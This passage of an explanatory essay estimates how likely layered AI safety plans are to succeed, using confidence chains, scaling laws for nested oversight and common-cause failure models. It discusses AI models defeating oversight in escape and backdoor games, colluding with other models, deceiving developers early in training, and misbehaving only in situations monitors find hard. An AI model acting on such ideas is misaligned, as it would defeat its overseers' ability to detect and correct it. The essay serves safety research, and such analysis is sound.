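They also call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and recommend about the same high level of confidence in every claim. Making the levels equal has little effect by itself. The illustrative confidences average 0.75, and four links at 0.75 would give 0.316 instead of 0.302. The number of links has a larger effect. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that multiplying the confidences of 15 to 25 "high" confidence claims might give "medium". If "high" means 95%, a figure they use for trial calculations, 15 such claims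 give 0.46 and 25 give 0.28.

Engineers have mostly avoided such calculations. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lists several likely reasons. Nobody can say why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not, and a reader may mistake 0.93 confidence in a claim for a 7% chance that the system fails. One established method needs four numbers for each piece of evidence and at least three more for each step. There is also little empirical evidence that the methods give trustworthy results.

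Diemert and Weber's alternative is a small programming language in which engineers write ratings such as "high" or "very low" and set their own rules for combining them. Engineers still have to choose rules that suit a chain. The built-in rule for merging evidence takes an average, so "medium" and "very low" give "low", but if both claims had to hold, the result could be no better than "very low".

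In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) have since added a requirement to Assurance 2.0 that developers list the simplifications in a safety case and show that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. The product rule's assumption that the links are independent would belong on that list. Their trials covered a published argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone and a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but they haven't yet given decision-makers the tests of understanding they designed.

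### Carrying uncertainty along the chain

A confidence of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly split or that there is no evidence. The product rule treats both cases alike. *Subjective logic*, a form of probability calculus, distinguishes them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate confidence across a whole argument.

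In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability that the claim would have with no evidence either way. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against,

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

where W, usually 2, sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. The expected probability is b + a × u. With a base rate of 0.5, a claim with no evidence has the opinion (0, 0, 1), and one with 49 pieces of evidence on each side has (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). Both have an expected probability of 0.5, but one more result would move the first much further than the second.

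In subjective logic, when two claims must both hold, their disbeliefs combine as d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂, the usual formula for the chance that at least one of two independent things goes wrong. The expected probabilities multiply, as in the product rule, and so do the base rates. These three conditions determine the combined opinion. Unlike the product alone, the opinion also shows how much of the expected probability is based on evidence.

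Here are illustrative opinions that match the illustrative confidences, each with a base rate of 0.5:

| Link | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| L3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| L4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.302 |

The expected probability is still 0.302, but more than a third of the total is uncertainty. A decision-maker could reasonably ask for more research. If nearly all of the remaining 0.7 were disbelief, looking for a different plan would be more sensible.

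Herd and colleagues also reduce confidence for each step of reasoning, much as Barrett and colleagues do for side-claims. In their worked example, every step from a premise to a conclusion has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with perfect evidence, the top claim has a belief of only 0.86, because the weakest route to it has three such steps. With more realistic evidence, the top claim has 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

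The method has two weaknesses for safety plans. First, it assumes that the opinions rest on separate bodies of evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false, for instance when several metrics use the same dataset. Opinions about debate would have this problem, since most of the experiments share a dataset. Second, the base rates multiply along the chain. With no evidence and a base rate of 0.5 for each link, the expected probability is about 0.06 for four links and about 0.001 for ten, so the result depends entirely on how many links someone has divided the plan into.

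### A chain with measured steps

The calculations so far use assumed confidences. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one step of a chain succeeds and then calculates the rest. The chain is *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. In the plan of Bowkis and colleagues, each generation of AI agents similarly helps to check the next.

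Engels and colleagues had language models play four games between an overseer, the "Guard", and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, the "Houdini":

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters who argue for opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for a hidden flaw that the Houdini has put into a program.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

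From the results they gave each model an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have, once as Guard and once as Houdini. If the ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. They then fitted lines showing how each rating rises with a model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

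Nested oversight works only if every step succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiplied together the Guard's chances of success at each step. Adding steps narrows the ability gap at each one, which raises the Guard's chance there, but it also means more steps must succeed. For example, suppose the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in the game, and each side's skill in the game rises one point for every point of general ability. Their formula gives the Guards a 15% chance of succeeding at every step with one step, 18% with two, 16% with three and 14% with four.

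With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game, the chain's probability of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were lower against stronger Houdinis. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time.

Only the single-step percentages come from experiments. None of the experiments ran a chain in which one overseen model went on to oversee the next, and Engels and colleagues note that errors could build up or shrink along a real chain. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and they behaved deceptively because they were prompted to, so the percentages are weak evidence about present systems. The study is more useful for showing that experiments can supply the numbers for a chain, at least when every step is of the same kind.

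Engels and colleagues also consider a developer who must repeat the whole process at regular intervals and permanently loses control after a single failure. If each round fails with probability p, the chance of keeping control through n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 10% chance of failure per round, the chance of keeping control falls below one half after seven rounds.

This treats the rounds as independent, which is doubtful if every round uses the same method. Suppose the method either always works or fails a fifth of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The first round still has a 10% chance of failing. But the chance of getting through ten rounds is 55%, compared with 35% for independent rounds, because each success makes it more likely that the method always works.

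### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think people should not make staged estimates at all. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. On Silver's numbers, Trump's chance of passing the last two would have been at most 25%.

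The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. The explainer *multiple stage fallacy* gives three ways in which such estimates go wrong:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities, or fail to change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone well.
- They leave out alternative routes, so that some of the "necessary" stages are not necessary.
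- They tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a longer list of stages produces a smaller answer.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should give up the method. But according to the same explainer, Silver's low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people, and his mistake was in the figures for the later stages.

All three problems can affect a safety plan. The shared condition above is an example of the first. Someone who used 0.7 for L3 without considering what L2's success would imply about the judges would underestimate the illustrative plan's chance of success. The seven-day claim is an example of the second. For the third, suppose a cautious expert will not go above 0.8 for any claim about future AI. The same plan then gets at most 0.41 if it is divided into four links, and at most 0.07 if it is divided into twelve.

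The fallacy makes the outcome at the end of the chain look too unlikely. It therefore understates the chance of success for a safety plan and the danger in an estimate such as Joe Carlsmith's, where the last stage is a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's staged estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, jefftk (2016) answered each of the charges. His probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages, as he had noted in a footnote. He knew of no other route with a real chance of success. He had noticed that an early version gave too much weight to vague "other" causes of failure, and had corrected it. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he would have signed up if the probability had been high enough. But he agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb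 what they would imply, and he took this as a reason to trust such estimates less.

jefftk argues for staged estimates by pointing to their success in business. Companies predict how many website visitors will buy something by estimating the share that gets through each step, which he says works much better than guessing the final share directly. But companies can count how many people reach each step, so their success is weak evidence that the method works for stages that rest on judgement, as most links in an AI safety plan do.

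The chain rule is a theorem, so the objection is to the numbers people put into it, and giving up on stages would not remove that difficulty. van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses the claim that people make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply probabilities along a chain of independent events, which would make a long chain look more likely than it is. As *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes, an argument can also inflate a probability by listing many alternative routes to the same outcome and giving each a moderate chance.

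A better response is to estimate the same probability in more than one way and check whether the answers agree. For example, a forecaster could ask an expert directly for the chance that L1 and L2 both hold. If the expert's confidence is, for illustration, 0.9 in L1 and 0.6 in L2, the answer has to lie between 0.5 and 0.6. An answer of 0.7 would be inconsistent with those confidences. An answer of 0.58 would be consistent but higher than their product, 0.54, so the forecaster should ask what the two links have in common.

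## How much does a second layer add?

A second layer can raise the chance that the whole plan succeeds because it backs up one link in the chain, while adding another link can only lower that chance. How much the second layer adds depends on whether it works in the cases where the first one fails.

### What the backup does when the first layer has failed

If n layers fail independently, with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, then

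P(all fail) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

and the link holds with probability 1 minus that product. Two independent layers that each fail once in a hundred times would fail together once in ten thousand.

The weakest link in the illustrative plan is L2, at a confidence of 0.6. It is the claim that a good debater is mostly honest. Suppose the developers add a second method of keeping the agent honest, which works half the time. If the two methods fail independently, they both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Confidence in the link then rises to 0.8, and the plan's chance of success from 0.302 to 0.403.

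If the methods might not be independent, the calculation needs a conditional probability:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(backup fails | first fails)

This is the chain rule applied to failures, so it is always exact. It does not include the backup's overall success rate. Suppose the illustrative backup works half the time overall but fails in 80% of the cases where debate fails. Both methods then fail with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so confidence in the link is 0.68. The plan's chance of success is 0.343, which means the backup adds four percentage points instead of ten.

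One shared condition is enough to produce that 80%. In the earlier illustration, the human judges were free of systematic bias with probability 0.5, and L2 failed 10% of the time with unbiased judges and 70% of the time with biased ones. Suppose the backup relies on the same judges and fails 10% of the time if they are unbiased and 90% if they are biased. It still works half the time overall, but the two methods fail together with probability

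0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.32

If debate has failed, the judges are probably biased, which would probably make the backup fail too. If L3 also depends on the judges, as it did in that illustration, the backup raises the plan's chance of success from 0.356 to 0.399, which is about the same gain.

A forecaster who doesn't know how the two methods are related can only say that, with the backup, L2's probability of success is between 0.6 and 1 and the plan's is between 0.302 and 0.504. The lower figures apply if the backup works only when debate does.

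A backup can also be valuable even if it usually fails. One that worked in only 30% of cases, all of them cases where debate had failed, would raise L2 to 0.9 and the plan to 0.454. Developers should therefore test a backup on cases that got past the first layer, because its success rate on ordinary cases doesn't measure how often it catches the first layer's failures.

### Causes that disable every layer

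One reason engineers want independent layers is that testing a single system for very high reliability takes too long. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the example of a safety system that shuts down a nuclear reactor on demand. To be 99% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands, a developer has to see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. Showing that it fails at most once in a million would take about 4.6 million. If two systems failed independently, showing one in 1,000 for each would be enough to show one in a million for the pair. But Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers cannot assume independence and have to measure how often the two systems fail together.

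The simplest way to allow for common causes is the *beta-factor model*. It divides each layer's failures into a share β that comes from causes disabling every layer at once, and a remainder that strikes each layer independently. For n layers that each fail with probability q,

P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because it slightly miscounts cases in which both kinds of failure happen together. Here are the results for illustrative layers that each fail 10% of the time, with a tenth of the failures shared:

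| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

The second layer helps a lot, and the third still helps. Further layers add almost nothing, because shared causes alone make all the layers fail 1% of the time. With three layers, halving β would lower the chance that they all fail to 0.59%, while adding two more layers would lower it only to 1.00%. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, leaves out the independent term, which makes little difference here once there are three layers.

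β is hard to choose. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a 1981 British study that had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. Over that range, the three illustrative layers would all fail together 0.8% to 4% of the time. The study also considered a system that needs any two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 times. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but only 0.5% of the time with realistic common causes.

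Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Careful work might remove shared faults as quickly as other faults, or it might mostly remove the others. Suppose engineers halve each illustrative layer's failure rate to 5%. If β stays at 0.1, three layers fail together about 0.5% of the time. But if they leave the shared causes untouched, β rises to 0.2 and joint failure stays at about 1%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which possibility is more realistic.

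In the model, a cause also counts as shared only if it disables every layer. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists the model alongside more detailed ones, such as the alpha-factor model, which gives separate probabilities for a failure that disables two components, three components and so on. The detailed models need more data than alignment researchers have. Looking for shared causes is worthwhile even without good numbers. The NRC reports that an increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk from the plant deficiencies it evaluates.

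### Situations that are hard for everyone

Layers can fail together from an obvious common cause, such as a flood in a basement, but they can also fail together when separate teams build them and they share no parts. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how this can happen without any contact between the teams.

They were studying a practice in which several teams write the same program separately, so that a mistake by one team does not defeat the whole system. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might have written that would fail in situation x. This measures how hard the situation is. In any one situation, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which situation will come up. Averaging over situations gives

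P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over situations and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies between them. The squared average is the result that independence would give. The variance is never negative, so separately built programs do at best as well as independent ones, and they do that well only if every situation is equally hard.

Suppose two layers each fail with probability 0.02 in 90% of situations and 0.82 in the other 10%, the hard ones. Each layer's average failure rate is 10%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. Because the same situations are hard for both layers, the variance of the failure rate across situations, 0.0576, must be added, and both fail 6.8% of the time. When the first layer fails, there is an 82% chance that the situation is a hard one, so the second layer also fails about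 68% of the time.

Littlewood describes a similar model for hardware, which R. P. Hughes developed separately. His example is an emergency cooling system with two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. At the extreme, any given conditions stop either every such pump or none, so a second pump adds nothing.

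The benefit of a second layer depends on how much difficulty varies, and a low failure rate does not make layers independent. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% for independent coins. The difference is small because the two conditions are nearly alike. Difficulty varies much more in an example from Littlewood and colleagues, where programs fail on 0.58% of inputs and all the failures fall on rare, difficult inputs. Adding a second program lowers the failure rate only to 0.37%, whereas independence would give about 0.003%.

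More layers help in this model, but slowly. With the illustrative values of 0.02 and 0.82, three layers fail together 5.5% of the time, five layers 3.7% and ten layers 1.4%. The same may be true of the checker in the debate sketch, which puts each research paper through several debates. Repeated debates would catch almost every obvious fake, but a subtle one that each debate missed 82% of the time would get through ten debates about one time in seven.

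These averages, like the Swiss cheese model, assume that situations come up by chance. An AI system that could recognise the hard 10% and misbehave only there would get past both layers 67% of the time, even if those situations were rare in ordinary use. So for a plan that has to work against a scheming model, the joint failure rate in the worst situations is more informative than the average.

Eckhardt and Lee's own calculations were for programs that take a majority vote, rather than layers where any one is enough. In one hypothetical case, a single program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the aim was to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under their model, seventeen were needed. Adding programs can also make voting less reliable, because if more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, a larger panel is more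 likely to get it wrong. In one of their examples, the best number of programs was seven. Adding layers cannot increase joint failure in this way when any one layer is enough.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible group of three would have voted, and the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Critics nevertheless often cited the joint failures as a reason to give up on separate versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), and again found excess joint failures and a benefit from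 voting.

Reliability varied a lot around the average. Some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three were less reliable than some of the single versions, so a developer who relies on one pair of layers cannot assume it will do as well as the average pair.

### Making the layers different on purpose

If layers fail together because the same situations are hard for each of them, developers can try to build layers that find different situations hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. If a developer builds one layer by method A and the other by method B, each method has its own measure of difficulty, and

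P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if situations that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If you use the same method twice, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

The two illustrative layers each fail 82% of the time in their hard situations, which make up 10% of the total, and 2% of the time elsewhere. If their hard situations are the same, they fail together 6.8% of the time. This falls to 3.6% if half of the hard situations are the same, and to 0.36% if none are, compared with 1% for independent layers. In theory, then, deliberately making the layers different can do more than remove a common cause of failure.

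The judges in the debate plan show what this could mean for L2. Three backups with the same overall success rate would give the illustrative plan different chances of success. The chance was 0.343 with the backup that relied on the same judges. It would be 0.403 with a backup that worked half the time whether or not the judges were biased, and 0.433 with one that worked 70% of the time when the judges were biased but only 30% when they weren't.

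A weaker backup can be a better choice than a second copy of the same method. For example, if a method fails 10% of the time on average and its backup fails 30% of the time in every situation, the two fail together 3% of the time, less than half as often as two copies of the first method would. A backup that failed more than 68% of the time in every situation would be worse than a second copy. Littlewood and colleagues make the general point that two methods that are both inferior to the best ones can make a better pair if they differ enough.

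Littlewood shows that with two types of layer, A and B, and no reason to prefer two As to two Bs, one of each is better on average than two of the same type. With five layers and only three types, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. These results assume that it is enough for any one layer to work. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the results can fail to hold for a majority vote among three versions, where a mixed group may do worse than three built by the same method.

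Layers that look different may still have a high covariance. For example, two monitoring tools from different companies may both have learned from the same examples of bad behaviour. Littlewood and colleagues think that even using different physical sensors is not enough evidence that the software behind them will fail independently. They also know of no way to show in advance that a real system will have negative covariance.

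Developers can estimate the covariance if they record how each layer performs in each kind of situation. Littlewood illustrates this with an invented record of 20 demands on a system with two components of type A and two of type B. He sorts the demands by operating environment, estimates how often each type fails in each environment, multiplies the two estimates within each environment, and then averages over environments. This gives a failure rate of 6.6% for a mixed pair, compared with 9.1% for two As and 7.6% for two Bs. Multiplying the overall failure rates would have given 2.9%. AI developers could do the equivalent by running both layers on the same attacks and sorting the results by type of attack.

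Improving the layers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. AI developers could have the same problem if they tuned every layer against one library of known attacks. Each layer would get better at stopping those attacks, but attacks outside the library would remain hard for all of them to stop.

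### Backing up each link or the whole plan

Developers with the resources to build everything twice could give every link its own backup, or prepare a second complete plan. If all the parts are independent and each backup is as good as the original, the illustrative links rise to 0.99, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.96. Their product is 0.73. Two complete plans, each with a 0.302 chance, give only

1 − (1 − 0.302)² = 0.51

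Backing up each link works better than duplicating the whole plan because a working part from one copy can replace a failed part in the other. If L1 fails in the first copy and L2 fails in the second, two separate plans both fail, but a plan with interchangeable parts can use L1 from the second copy and L2 from the first. Four links with two versions each can combine in sixteen ways, and only one combination has to work, while two separate plans allow only two of those combinations.

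The calculation changes if the backups can fail for the same reasons as the links they protect, which is likely when both belong to the same plan. The table shows illustrative results for the same four links.

| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One plan, no backups | 0.30 |
| Every link backed up, all independent | 0.73 |
| Every link backed up, each backup failing in 60% of the cases where its link fails | 0.52 |
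| Every link backed up, each backup failing in 80% of those cases | 0.40 |
| A second, independent plan that is equally good | 0.51 |
| A second, independent plan with a 0.2 chance of success | 0.44 |

So a second plan is better than backups for individual links once those backups fail more than about 60% of the times they are needed. At 80%, even a noticeably worse plan would be a better addition, as long as it was independent of the first.

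A wholly different plan also protects against mistakes in the first plan's structure. The illustrative side-claim that the four links are enough to make the agent safe had a probability of 0.9. Backups for those links can't raise the plan's probability of success above 0.9, because they don't cover a condition that nobody listed. A plan that works in a different way may not need the missing condition. For example, UK AISI's sketch for controlling a possibly hostile model does not depend on the agent being honest. It would still share some causes of failure with the debate plan, such as weak datacentre security.

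Parts from different plans are often not interchangeable. A guarantee that training produces good debaters is useless to a plan without debates, so developers who want to combine very different methods may have to combine whole plans.

However, two plans count as layers only if both are running or if developers can switch to the second before the first one's failure does serious harm. If nobody notices that the first plan has failed, nobody will switch. If the developers in the illustration had only a 50% chance of noticing the failure in time, an equally good second plan would raise the chance of success to 0.41 instead of 0.51. The same applies to any backup on standby, such as the hospital's generator.

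### When a backup makes things worse

The formulas so far assume that adding a layer leaves everything else unchanged. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that this assumption can be badly wrong, using the protection of nuclear sites as his main case. Adding guards may make a site less secure, because each new guard might help an attacker from the inside. Guards may also take less care when they expect others to catch what they miss. Managers who feel safer may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

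The insider problem arises because a guard can be both a layer and a link. Any one guard may be enough to stop an intruder, but if a single traitor can let an intruder in, every guard has to be loyal. If each guard has, say, a one-in-1,000 chance of being a traitor, a team of ten has about a 1% chance of including at least one. An AI model that monitors another AI could create the same problem if its job gave it access to sensitive systems and it turned out to be untrustworthy.

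Littlewood and colleagues note that complex redundant structures introduce new forms of unreliability. They also report that Boeing decided against using separately written software versions in its 777 aircraft. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 families.

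Extra layers can also block good work. Suppose each debate in the checker's series wrongly rejects 5% of sound papers, independently of the others. Requiring papers to pass five debates would then block about 23% of sound papers, and researchers would have a reason to look for ways around the check.

A backup with harmful side effects can still improve a plan if its benefit is larger than the harm. In the illustrative plan, the independent backup raises L2's chance of holding from 0.6 to 0.8, so side effects would have to defeat the link in a quarter of the cases where it would otherwise hold to cancel the gain. For the backup that fails in 80% of the cases where debate fails, the figure is about 12%. Smaller side effects are enough to cancel the gain when a link is already reliable. If L1, at 0.9, had a backup that failed in 80% of the cases where L1's first layer failed, the figure would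 be a little over 2%.

Complacency can also cancel the benefit of a second layer. Suppose the researchers working on honesty relax because they know about the correlated backup, and their method's chance of working falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Both methods then fail together 40% of the time, as often as the honesty method failed when it had no backup. To cancel the benefit of the independent backup, the chance would have to fall to 0.2.

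Published evidence doesn't settle how common such effects are. The tenfold average improvement in Knight and Leveson's experiment supports redundancy, but they calculated the votes from records of each version's failures. Nobody operated the combined systems, so the experiment could not detect complacency or faults in the voting machinery. Littlewood and colleagues found no reports of catastrophic accidents from software design faults in the industrial systems that used diverse versions, but they had too little data to say how much diversity had contributed. Sagan's objection is therefore a reason to count the side effects of each proposed backup, especially when the link it protects is already strong or similar to the backup.

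## How often do AI safety methods fail together?

Nobody can yet count how often alignment methods would fail together, because the failures that matter most would happen in systems more capable than today's. Researchers can still work out which conditions would make each method fail and look for overlap, or measure how often today's programs and models make the same mistakes.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

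In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) look for failure modes that safety techniques share. They define a *failure mode* as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques:

- *Human feedback* trains a model towards the outputs that human raters prefer.
- *AI feedback* does the same with ratings from an AI that follows a written set of principles.
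- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a strong model on the answers of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.
- *Debate* rewards the AI that wins an argument in front of a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- *Scientist AI* would be a system built to explain and predict rather than to pursue goals.
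- *Iterated amplification* has a person split a hard task among weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

For each technique they considered seven failure modes:

- *Safety tax*: the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers skip it.
- *Capability*: AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- *Early deception*: models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
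- *Collusion*: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- *Hard evaluation*: judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- *Generalisation*: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode.

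| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
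| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the methods closest to current practice, and they share five failure modes. The only other failure mode that affects any of them is collusion, which human feedback avoids because its ratings come directly from people. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same failure modes in the table, so it gives no reason to expect either to work where the other fails.

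Debate has five failure modes and shares all of them with AI feedback. It shares only one, generalisation, with representation engineering.

Most entries rest on a short argument. Dung and Mai list capability as a problem for debate because people may eventually be unable to follow the debaters, much as gorillas could not judge a debate between humans. They list it as a problem for AI feedback because they know of no demonstration in which the AI giving the ratings was much weaker than the model it rated. Hard evaluation is not a problem for representation engineering, which does not depend on anyone judging answers. But developers apply representation engineering after a model has gained its abilities, and a model that was deceptive by then might be able to trick it.

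### What the number of shared failure modes leaves out

A shared failure mode matters more if it is likely, but the table doesn't show how likely each one is. Suppose the developers of the illustrative plan back up L2, the claim that a good debater is mostly honest, with representation engineering. Debate fails at L2 with probability 0.4, and the two methods share only one failure mode, bad generalisation. If bad generalisation causes three-quarters of debate's failures and always makes the backup fail too, the probability of L2 rises to at most 0.7, and the plan's chance of success rises from 0.302 to at most 0.353. If it causes only a tenth of debate's failures, the plan's chance of success could reach 0.484.

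Two techniques can also fail together without sharing a failure mode, if the separate conditions that defeat them occur at once. For example, collusion could defeat debate while early deception defeats representation engineering. A model inclined to deceive its developers may well be inclined to collude with other models, so collusion and early deception would probably tend to occur together.

Dung and Mai deliberately studied general failure modes, which can affect many different techniques, and left out specific ones, such as the possibility that people find falsehoods as persuasive as truths in a debate. This is a sensible way to look for common causes, but it makes the techniques look more alike than a full list of failure modes would. The table has 27 "yes" entries out of 49, but this fraction doesn't estimate how often the techniques would fail together. The analysis also leaves out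 monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a misaligned system, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques in the table.

### Where the table and the text disagree

Dung and Mai explain their entries in prose, and at least five of the 49 conflict with something they write.

| Technique | Failure mode | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
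| Iterated amplification | Early deception | not prone | AIs working on subtasks may be prone to deception |
| Iterated amplification | Collusion | not prone | those AIs may also collude |
| Scientist AI | Capability | unclear | prone |
| Representation engineering | Generalisation | prone | prone in one passage, not prone in another |
| Representation engineering | Safety tax | not prone | low cost in one passage, a moderate tax in another |

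The entries for iterated amplification matter most. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two, and it shares three with AI feedback instead of one. Dung and Mai call the technique promising because it has so few failure modes.

Dung and Mai mark debate as not prone to early deception because theorems show that honest strategies succeed in idealised debates. This entry is also hard to reconcile with the debate sketch, which has no robust guarantee against exploration hacking, where a model holds back strategies during training. A model that was deceptive from early on would have a motive to do this. If debate were prone to early deception, it would have the same six failure modes as AI feedback and would share two with representation engineering.

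Dung and Mai (2026) published the conference version in July with the same table and the same contradictions. They describe the scoring as exploratory and uncertain, and they report no scores from anyone else, so nobody knows how closely two informed people would agree. Since Dung and Mai themselves gave conflicting answers for five entries, other scorers would probably disagree with them on more than five.

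Single entries are therefore weak evidence. The overlap among the three techniques closest to present practice is better supported, because none of the five contradictions involves them. Dung and Mai also give a plausible cause for the overlap: all three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, and all three need someone or something to judge its answers.

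### Which research the analysis favours

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prioritise a technique that fails in unusual conditions over a more reliable one that fails when other techniques do. Littlewood's models of diverse software support the same preference. Dung and Mai also think developers should proceed more cautiously with dangerous systems if the failures of the available techniques are highly correlated.

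Dung and Mai see a large opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering. To test whether the combination works, researchers would have to fit debate into the usual way of training models and check whether a small amount of debate is enough to prevent early deception. They think the leading AI companies are well placed to do this because those companies already have the infrastructure.

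They also consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising. They doubt that private companies would accept the cost and risk falling behind, but think publicly funded projects might. They prefer Scientist AI to iterated amplification because it doesn't depend on human labelling and has no obvious performance ceiling. They want political action to make developers more willing and able to pay for safety, and to influence the course of AI development, since capability jumps threaten most of the techniques. They also recommend research on generalisation in particular, because six of the seven techniques are prone to generalisation failures.

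Some of these combinations may not be possible. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering can all be added to present training methods. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI would need new architectures. According to the table, adding representation engineering to the three techniques closest to present practice would reduce the number of failure modes shared by every technique from five to two: early deception and generalisation. Also adding debate would leave only generalisation, if the table's entry on debate and deception is right.

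Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure modes in the table, but this makes them an even better pair only if developers adopt Scientist AI. Its one definite failure mode is its safety tax, and developers who refuse to accept that tax never have that layer at all.

### Programs written separately

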